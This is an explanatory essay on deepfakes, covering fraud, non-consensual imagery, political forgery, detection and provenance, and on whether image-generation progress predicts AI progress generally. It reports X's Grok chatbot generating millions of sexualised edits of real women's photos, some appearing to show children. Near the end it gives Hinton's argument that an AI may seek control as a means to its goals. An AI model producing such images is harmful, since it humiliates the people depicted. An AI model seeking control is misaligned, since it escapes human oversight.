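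Viewers who keep trusting video as they used to will believe many fakes, but those who become more skeptical will also give less weight to true recordings, which helps anyone caught on camera. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2018. A liar can benefit even if nobody has made a fake, as long as the public believes that somebody could have.

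The calculation treats the video as the only evidence. Witnesses, footage from other cameras and the publisher's track record can also support or undermine a claim, and easier forgery weakens most of these much less than it weakens the video itself.

### Who raised the alarm

At a conference in November 2017, Goodfellow, who led the invention of GANs, called people's ability to rely on video "a little bit of a fluke, historically", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017). He said societies had informed themselves without photographs or film before and might have to get used to doing so again. He also conceded that people had long altered pictures with Photoshop and that AI was speeding up something already possible. In MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), he doubted that technology alone could solve the problem and suggested teaching children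 critical thinking through debating classes.

The same profile quoted Hany Farid, a professor who specialises in detecting manipulated media, as saying, "We're fundamentally in a weak position." He was trying to identify fake videos using the slight changes in a face's colour as a person breathes, but expected the generators to adapt.

The warnings reached a much larger audience in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google that May so that he could speak freely. *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* (AI Business), citing the New York Times, reports that his immediate worry was that deepfakes would fill the internet until ordinary people would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with him and Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times the same month that he saw "danger to political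 systems, to democracy". *Big Tech's arms race threatens 'the very nature of truth'* (Bove, 2023) reports the remark as part of a complaint about companies racing to release AI products, so Bengio was worried about more than forged recordings.

He was more specific in February 2024, when he signed an open letter called "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put it together, according to Reuters' *'AI godfather', others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* (2024). The letter argued that rapid progress in AI was making deepfakes much easier to create, and named sexual imagery, fraud and political disinformation as their main uses. It asked governments to:

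- make deepfake child pornography fully criminal;
- punish anyone who knowingly creates or helps to spread harmful deepfakes;
- require AI companies to prevent their products from making them.

More than 400 people had signed the open letter on deepfakes by the first morning, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and two former presidents of Estonia, as Claims Journal's *‘AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024) reports. Two days later it had over 850 signatories, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), which noted that the United States had no federal law aimed at deepfakes. The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* also names as signatories Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and Frances Haugen, who had leaked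 internal documents from Facebook.

By 2026 Farid was much gloomier. On a podcast in January, he rated the threat from deepfakes "twelve" on a scale of one to ten, according to *LOL στην κόλαση* (2026), a column in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea that draws on the Financial Times. He said "I feel like I'm going blind" in a New York Times profile summarised in PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). In July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported his view that deepfakes were evading tools he had built to catch them. Farid is a leading expert on deepfakes, but he also co-founded GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection.

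### Whether people can tell, across several media

Farid told the Financial Times that people can no longer generally tell real material from generated material. In his laboratory's experiments, however, people correctly judge an image, sound clip or video about 65% of the time, which is better than guessing. He expects people scrolling quickly through emotional posts to do worse.

Other work covering several media gives similar or lower figures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites Frank and colleagues (2024), who tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China on images, audio and text. Participants often did no better than chance and tended to call generated items human-made. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, of which 17, with 2,285 participants in total, reported no confidence that people could beat chance.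 Counting studies this way is crude, since the 17 averaged only 134 participants each and some may have been too small to detect a modest ability.

People's accuracy also varies with the material. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) classified only 37.5% of scam calls correctly. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) spotted 79% of clips animated from a still picture but only 43% of those made from text.

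The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, also concludes that people often do no better than chance. It reports that people took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. That figure appears to come from Barrington, Cooper and Farid's experiment, where it measured how closely a clone resembled the speaker, not how often listeners failed to notice that a voice was generated.

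When fakes are rare, most of the clips rejected by a viewer with 65% accuracy will be real. If 10 clips in 1,000 are fake and the viewer judges both kinds correctly 65% of the time, they will reject 6 or 7 of the fakes and about 347 of the 990 real clips, so 98% of the rejected clips are real. Telling people to be more suspicious leads them to reject even more real clips, unless it also makes them more accurate.

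### Voice-clone fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of people acting on a false recording. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar cases, as well as people who sent smaller sums after hearing what they took for a relative's voice. Voice cloning suits this kind of fraud because the victim hears a single call under pressure and has no other recording to compare it with.

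Nobody knows how much money people lose to scams that use cloned voices. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total includes callers who lied about who they were without copying a voice. Fraudsters pretended to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning existed. Victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime, and those who do report it may not know whether a computer generated the voice. The OECD's database of AI incidents shows a large rise since 2021 in reports involving generated content, though this partly depends on how much the press covers the subject.

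So the record confirms that the method works and that criminals use it, but it doesn't show how many victims would have paid an impostor who hadn't used a cloned voice.

### Sexual images made without consent

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual images, which can do harm without deceiving anyone. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if every classmate knows it is fake.

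In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% (about 350 people) said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Some may have been wrong about how an image was made, and other respondents presumably never learned that images of them existed. In the UK, 15% of adults said they had seen deepfake pornography. Most "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude, explicitly target women.

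The report also repeats an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. The company Deeptrace gave the same percentage in 2019, when it counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. If the estimate comes from that count, it describes a time when making a deepfake took some skill, and it may not hold now that millions of people generate video for fun.

The largest known episode began in the last days of 2025, when users of X found that Grok, the site's chatbot, would edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in revealing clothing, and it doesn't show how many images were of real people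 who had not agreed. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026, and a few days later said it would block edits that undressed real people. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

Previously, a user had to find a nudify app and then somewhere to post the picture. Grok made the picture and posted it in a single public reply, often under the woman's own post. The 2024 letter had asked that companies be held liable for this kind of product. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 had made it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images without consent, including generated ones, but it mainly targets the people who publish them and requires sites to remove images after a complaint.

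### Political deception and the "overblown" reply

Political forgery was the most widely predicted harm, but the evidence for it is weaker. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

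Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that more false material would make little difference, because the internet already contains far more than anyone reads, and most of the audience for it is a small group who go looking for it, often because they distrust mainstream news. Better fakes would also add little, because an old photograph with a false caption already works. And a forger would still have to get the fake in front of people.

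Studies of the 2024 elections mostly supported those who doubted that AI forgeries would do much harm. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases, which included satire and campaigns' translations of their candidates' speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that much of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the US result, though they had too little data on voters' behaviour to rule it out. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

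The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure of about 1% for content flagged as misleading on social media, though the two figures may rest on the same kind of company data. It also notes that AI companies' investigations of influence campaigns found little sign that people widely shared the material. In an experiment on written propaganda with 8,221 people, AI text raised agreement by about 21 percentage points and real covert propaganda by 23, so producing such text more cheaply doesn't change much if readers already had plenty of it.

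The 1% figure counts only items that somebody has both flagged as misleading and recognised as generated. A fake that fools the checkers either goes unflagged or counts as ordinary misinformation, so the figure becomes less reliable as fakes improve.

Evidence since 2025 weakens the reply in two places, one of which is distribution. In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI introduced feeds of short AI videos, so the companies that generated the clips were also showing them to users. Farid told PBS, the US public broadcaster, that such material is designed to get clicks and sell advertising. A clip made for that purpose can still mislead, and the feed gives it an audience. OpenAI later closed its Sora app, so such feeds may not last.

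The other is breaking news, especially war, when many people want footage and little of it exists. In December 2025 a video presented as an Israeli missile strike on an Iranian command room spread on X. Farid identified it as AI-generated within a few minutes, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper relaying the San Francisco Chronicle. Old photographs with false captions can also meet this demand, but a generator can produce the exact scene people want. Such cases show that fakes reach large audiences, but not that they change viewers' minds or votes, and on that question Simon and colleagues' argument still stands.

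The argument largely doesn't apply to fraud and sexual images. A fraudster needs only one victim to believe a faked call, and a bully can do harm by sharing a fake image in a class group chat, so neither depends on public demand for misinformation.

### Is half of what people watch fake?

In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* gave Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. World Journal worded it differently, saying that nearly half of what people come across online may be AI-generated or altered with AI. That wording would include an advertisement with an AI background, which few people would call a forgery. Neither report gives a sample or a method, so the number is an expert's impression.

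Farid's figure is also hard to reconcile with the 1% figure. If AI made half of all posts but only 1% of those flagged as misleading, checkers would have to flag other posts 99 times as often as AI posts. Some of that gap could be real, because most AI clips are harmless entertainment and checkers miss others, and the 1% figure is also older. But the two numbers clearly measure different things, and Farid's doesn't measure the share of news footage that is forged.

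### Doubt about authentic footage

Politicians and lawyers have already tried to use the liar's dividend. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. A similar claim would be harder to disprove if the only recording were a single clip from a witness's phone.

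The best experimental evidence on whether politicians gain by dismissing real scandals as fake is mixed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who learned of a politician's scandal and then of his response. When participants read about the scandal, politicians gained support by falsely calling it misinformation. When participants saw it on video, the tactic mostly failed. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before the public had seen convincing generated clips, so the video result may no longer hold. In Sarfraz and colleagues' much more recent test, viewers accepted real footage as real only 64% of the time.

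Farid's hardest case of 2026 was a genuine recording. In February, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a primary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American. President Trump's suggestion that it could have been somebody else's Tomahawk disputed who fired the missile, not whether the footage was real. Gândul's *Avertismentul unui expert mondial în demascarea deepfake-urilor*, a Romanian summary of the New York Times profile, reports that Farid's first instinct was that the clip was fake. He had spent the previous days looking at AI-generated bombings and plane crashes.

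He then checked it in several ways:

- The camera moved like a phone in a witness's hand, and the shadows fitted the scene.
- The sound of the explosion arrived after the impact, by a delay that suited the distance. Sound covers about 340 metres a second.
- The missile flew at a steady speed, and its length in pixels worked out at about 18 feet, which is right for a Tomahawk.
- The view matched a street in the city of Minab, a few dozen metres from a primary school.

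Farid watched the clip at least 100 times and had other specialists check his calculations, but he wrote only that they had found no convincing evidence of fakery. By then the video had at least 1.1 million views. In October, he said more firmly on CBS that it was authentic.

By comparison, he needed a few minutes for the fake command room. One impossible shadow can prove that a clip is fake, but correct shadows cannot prove that it is real, because a better generator might also get them right. As generators improve, authentic footage therefore takes longer to confirm. Courts and newsrooms can sometimes wait for the analysis, but a rumour during a war spreads in the meantime.

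CBS also reported that after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an AI-"enhanced" image of the scene circulated. Software that sharpens a blurred frame has to invent detail the camera did not record, as a video model does when it enlarges a clip. The event and the original footage were real, but an invented detail could mislead people about what someone was holding. Such a detail also gives others an excuse to doubt the original footage.

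### What watermarks and provenance records can establish

A watermark marks generated content when it is created. Google's SynthID makes small changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a trained detector can find. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers, software companies and news organisations support, a device or program instead attaches a provenance record, a digitally signed record of how it made or edited the file. The signature depends on the file's exact contents, so if the file is changed later, the two no longer match. Some cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10, can sign a photograph as they take it.

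| Result of the check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | A particular company's system generated or edited at least part of the item | Who made it, and whether they meant to deceive |
| No watermark found | Very little | Whether a system without watermarks made it |
| Valid signature from a camera | The file hasn't changed since that device signed it | Whether the scene was staged, or the caption is true |
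| No provenance record | Very little | Almost everything, since most authentic recordings have none |

A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a clip is real, and it is weaker when fewer generators add watermarks. Suppose half of 1,000 suspicious clips are fake, 60% of the fakes come from systems that add watermarks, and the detector finds 95% of those marks. It identifies 285 fakes, almost with certainty if false alarms are rare. But 215 of the other 715 clips are also fake, so a clip with no detected mark still has a 30% chance of being fake. Anyone can run an open model whose developer never added a watermark, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that skilled users can remove a watermark used on its own.

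Signed recordings are a more direct answer to the liar's dividend. In the bribery example, far fewer false accusations could be backed by a fake if the video had to carry a valid signature from a known camera, so a signed video would regain some of its old weight as evidence. The Minab clip had no such signature, as far as the published accounts show, so Farid had to measure shadows. For some time, signing will do little for witnesses' recordings, where it is needed most, because witnesses use whatever phone they own and may not want a file that can be traced to them.

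Other remedies have done worse in tests that the report cites. Warning labels on AI videos raised the share that participants recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so they still missed nearly four in five. Detection software performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the collections that developers use to test it. Labels and signatures also don't help a woman whose classmates or colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her. That harm calls for measures that stop systems from making such pictures or get them taken down quickly.

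## Alarm about the pace: image generation as evidence about AI in general

Fears of forgery concern what people might do with image generators. Some researchers have also drawn a broader conclusion from how quickly the pictures improved, and it would matter even if nobody ever forged anything. The argument has four steps:

1. Image generation improved faster than people expected.
2. It did so through general methods and more computing, with little built-in knowledge about pictures.
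3. The same methods and computing drive other abilities, such as writing software.
4. Those abilities may therefore also arrive before society is ready for them.

### Who has made the argument

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues printed four generated faces in a row, one for each year from 2014 to 2017. The first came from the original GAN paper and the last was one of Nvidia's celebrity portraits. They called this progress "even more striking" than progress in image recognition, where the best systems had gone from about 70% correct to 98%, past the human score of 95%. They treated such results as early indicators of what AI could do, because the techniques were often general-purpose, and thought AI might soon become competent at many more tasks that matter for security. The 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded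 the AI company Anthropic.

They also wrote that AI could now produce images nearly indistinguishable from photographs. In early 2018 this was true only of closely cropped faces, which are an easy case, so the series made image generation look more advanced than it was.

The argument reached a wider public in August 2022 through Kevin Roose's New York Times column *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022). Roose began by describing several days he had spent typing odd requests into DALL-E 2, which made images four times as detailed as the previous year's version did. He then turned to other fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, GPT-3 had written a book review for him, and more than a million people had signed up for a tool that completes computer code.

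The most specific forecast in the column is from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She had raised her estimate of the chance of "transformational" AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. By this she meant AI that could, for example, eliminate most white-collar jobs. Her reason was the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3, which is a language model rather than an image generator.

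Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors made a similar case in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in Science in May 2024. One co-author, Pieter Abbeel, had also co-written the DDPM paper. In their October 2023 draft, they pointed out that in 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems could write software, generate photorealistic scenes on demand, give advice on intellectual topics and help to steer robots.

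Both men's larger fears came chiefly from language models. When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He told MIT Technology Review that the largest language models had at most about one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suspected that these models had a better way of learning than the brain does. Bengio has said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind.

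Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who led the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, wrote in his 2023 essay *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* that five years earlier he would have expected commissioned art to be one of the last human tasks that AI automated, but it had turned out to be one of the first. He concluded that people have "terrible intuition" for which tasks are hard for AI.

That claim is more about the order in which AI gains abilities than about the pace. If people can't guess the order, some abilities may arrive sooner than they expect and others later. Sohl-Dickstein's estimate for broadly human-level AI was accordingly wide, at between 4 and 40 years.

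By 2025 Sohl-Dickstein was working at Anthropic and expected AI to be able to do people's intellectual work in roughly two to five years. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk to scientists, he based this on the growth of computing, scores on difficult tests and the length of the tasks that AI could complete (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025). He didn't use image generation as evidence, although he had helped to invent it.

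David Duvenaud, another prominent researcher, is concerned for different reasons. He holds a Canada Research Chair in Generative Models, according to the Vector Institute. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he said he feared that AI would make it easier for governments and other institutions to control people. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that competition would push companies and states to replace people with machines.

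### Alexander's bet on image models

DALL-E 2 often mixed up which object had which colour. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that such problems would go away within a few months of research, probably with a slightly better language model. Vitor, a reader, replied that the problems were fundamental because solving them required an internal model of the world, and the two bet $100 on it.

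Alexander gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at drawing each of five scenes, including "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick" and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five scenes, at least one attempt got every detail right.

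He claimed victory after only three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They rejected two of the three scenes Alexander had counted, in one case partly because a basketball was more orange than red. Alexander then agreed to wait. The scores over the full three years were:

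| Date | Image model | Scenes passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 5 |

The writer Gwern Branwen, whom they had named as judge in case of a dispute, agreed that Alexander had won. Some of the intermediate scores are less certain. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Imagen 3 with four of the five scenes, even though the model had only four attempts at each.

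Image models therefore improved faster than Vitor expected, but much more slowly than Alexander expected, since the "few months" became at least two and a half years. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. The 85 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but none did. Alexander mentions prediction markets that gave 62%. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen announced the failure but remained confident that a model would win by 2025.

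The bet also only partly supports the second step of the argument. Surge AI described Alexander's reasoning as the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more data and computing will fix most errors without fundamentally different models. But DALL-E 3 was trained on more detailed captions, and ChatGPT-4o made the language model itself part of the image generator. These changes went beyond scale, though they fit Alexander's guess that better language models would solve the problem.

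### What the bet left open

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had won but not that image models had mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He asked ChatGPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that it failed on a prompt that put a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven in the same scene.

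Marcus offered no evidence that companies had trained on the prompts. His new examples are also harder than the original five, because they involve bodies and objects that almost never appear in photographs, so the model could have failed them without having memorised the originals. Its failures still show that passing five prompts doesn't establish a general ability.

He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and so far his prediction is holding up. Models have since improved. In 2022 Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what image models got wrong, and in April 2026 Willison posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. But this is a single picture, and the best image models still failed most of the prompts in Hu, Bell and Zheng's much harder test.

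### What researchers predicted about music and speech

Surveys of AI researchers give a broader record than one bet. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), about 40 respondents answered each of two questions about music. The median forecast was 10.8 years for AI to produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, and 11.4 years for a song good enough for the US Top 40, which is about 2027 in both cases.

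*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the 2016 answers with answers from a 2019 survey. Forecasts for the Top 40 song and for speech as good as a voice actor's had not changed significantly, although generated faces had gone from blurred to photorealistic in those three years. Only 25 to 43 people answered each question in each survey, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI will produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. That is close to the forecast from seven years earlier.

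Music generation seems to be progressing roughly as forecast, since listeners in the 2025 experiment with Suno often couldn't pick out the generated song. That experiment did not test the stricter standard of imitating a particular artist well enough to fool experienced listeners.

Researchers changed their forecasts for AI in general much more. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so language models are a more likely cause of the change than AI-generated pictures or songs. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116, almost 70 years after 2047, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Such long-range forecasts depend on how the question is worded.

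The first step of the argument therefore holds for some people and some media. Sohl-Dickstein and Vitor underestimated image generation, while Alexander and the Metaculus forecasters overestimated how quickly it would learn composition. Sohl-Dickstein's account is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast, because he described his earlier expectation only after he knew the outcome.

### How much one ability reveals about another

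Even a real surprise is weak evidence about other abilities if someone picked the example because it was surprising. Suppose researchers work on 20 well-known tasks, and each has a 10% chance of a sudden leap within five years, for reasons that apply only to that task. The chance that at least one of them leaps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Pointing to that one afterwards shows almost nothing about the other 19. Brundage and colleagues noticed a related problem with their own evidence, since researchers often study a task heavily because it is tractable. They added that much of robotics had changed far less than image generation over the same decade.

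Improvement in several tasks at once is better evidence than improvement in one, so Roose's examples of proteins, text and code support the argument more than his pictures do. Methods also carry over between tasks, as when image and video researchers adopted the transformer from language models and their models improved with more computing in a similar way. But because image models use so much from language models, their progress since 2022 is only partly independent of the evidence from language.

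Image generation also had advantages that many other tasks lack. Brundage and colleagues listed conditions that make a task promising for AI, including plentiful examples of people doing it well, quick signals of progress and little need for common sense. The web supplied billions of captioned pictures, but it has far fewer complete records of how someone ran a laboratory or negotiated a contract.

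A picture or clip can usually get the physics wrong as long as it looks right, but a similar error in a bridge design can kill people.

Users can also discard failed pictures. If a model draws a scene correctly 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct picture, and a person can pick it out at a glance. Alexander's bet allowed this. In a long task, however, every step has to succeed. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

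The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar distinction in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He thinks where AI agents work well depends largely on how much harm their errors do. A tool that researches a question and writes a report is more useful than one that shops online, because a person can check the generated text before acting on it, while a wrong purchase costs money straight away.

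AI can also use repeated attempts in some reasoning tasks, much as an image generator does. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep one that passes, and software can check a formal mathematical proof. The inference from pictures to AI in general is therefore most plausible for work that is easy to check and safe to repeat, and weakest for actions that are hard to undo.

The research organisation METR now provides more direct evidence about long tasks. It measures how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In his 2025 talk, Sohl-Dickstein showed that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and projected that models would manage a full day's work in early 2027. METR's May 2026 update, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16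 hours or more, so models reached that point earlier than he had projected. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the tasks mostly involve software, where results are easy to check. Even so, these measurements are much better evidence about AI's ability to act than any series of generated faces.

### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun rejects both the inference and the alarm. He told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024 he wrote that people needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than themselves.

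He has two objections, and the first is that language models are the wrong design. Using the calculation about steps, he argues that a model which generates one token after another is more likely to go wrong the longer its answer gets. He also thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. In his talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 2 million bytes a second reaching the brain from the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes, as he does when objecting to predicting pixels, that AI needs to learn compact models of how the world works.

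He also objects that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He argues that people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can build machines with goals and limits that keep them under control. He expects AI to become safe through gradual engineering, as jet engines did.

Results since then have weakened the first objection more than the second. The calculation about steps assumes that a model can't correct its errors, but coding agents now run their programs, read the error messages and try again. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that AI learns from data much less efficiently than humans do, but said "it kind of doesn't matter if it works". He argued that whenever researchers had measured something AI couldn't do, AI soon learned to do it. That pattern can't cover abilities nobody has found a good way to measure. LeCun's claim is also mainly about the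 physical world, and the video models' poor physics scores support it.

After leaving Meta, LeCun started a company that develops world models, and in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. But he doesn't think human-level AI is necessarily far off. In October 2024 he said that his own approach would take years, if not a decade, which is sooner than the researchers' survey estimate of 2047. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio more about which methods will work and how dangerous the result will be than about how soon it could arrive.

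Hinton replies that an AI doesn't need a desire to dominate to be dangerous. Gaining more control will help it achieve almost any goal people give it, so it may seek control as a means. Bengio adds that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI will keep to the limits its designers set, and that laws and safety research take years to prepare. LeCun answers that nobody can design safety measures for a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet.

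Some of the alarm doesn't depend on who is right about this. Sohl-Dickstein thought it unlikely that a superintelligent AI would cause a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal, though he took the possibility seriously. His main fears also included harms that people could cause with AI even if it had no goals of its own: mass unemployment, surveillance, and text, sound and video that an AI adjusts to each viewer until they are as addictive as a drug.
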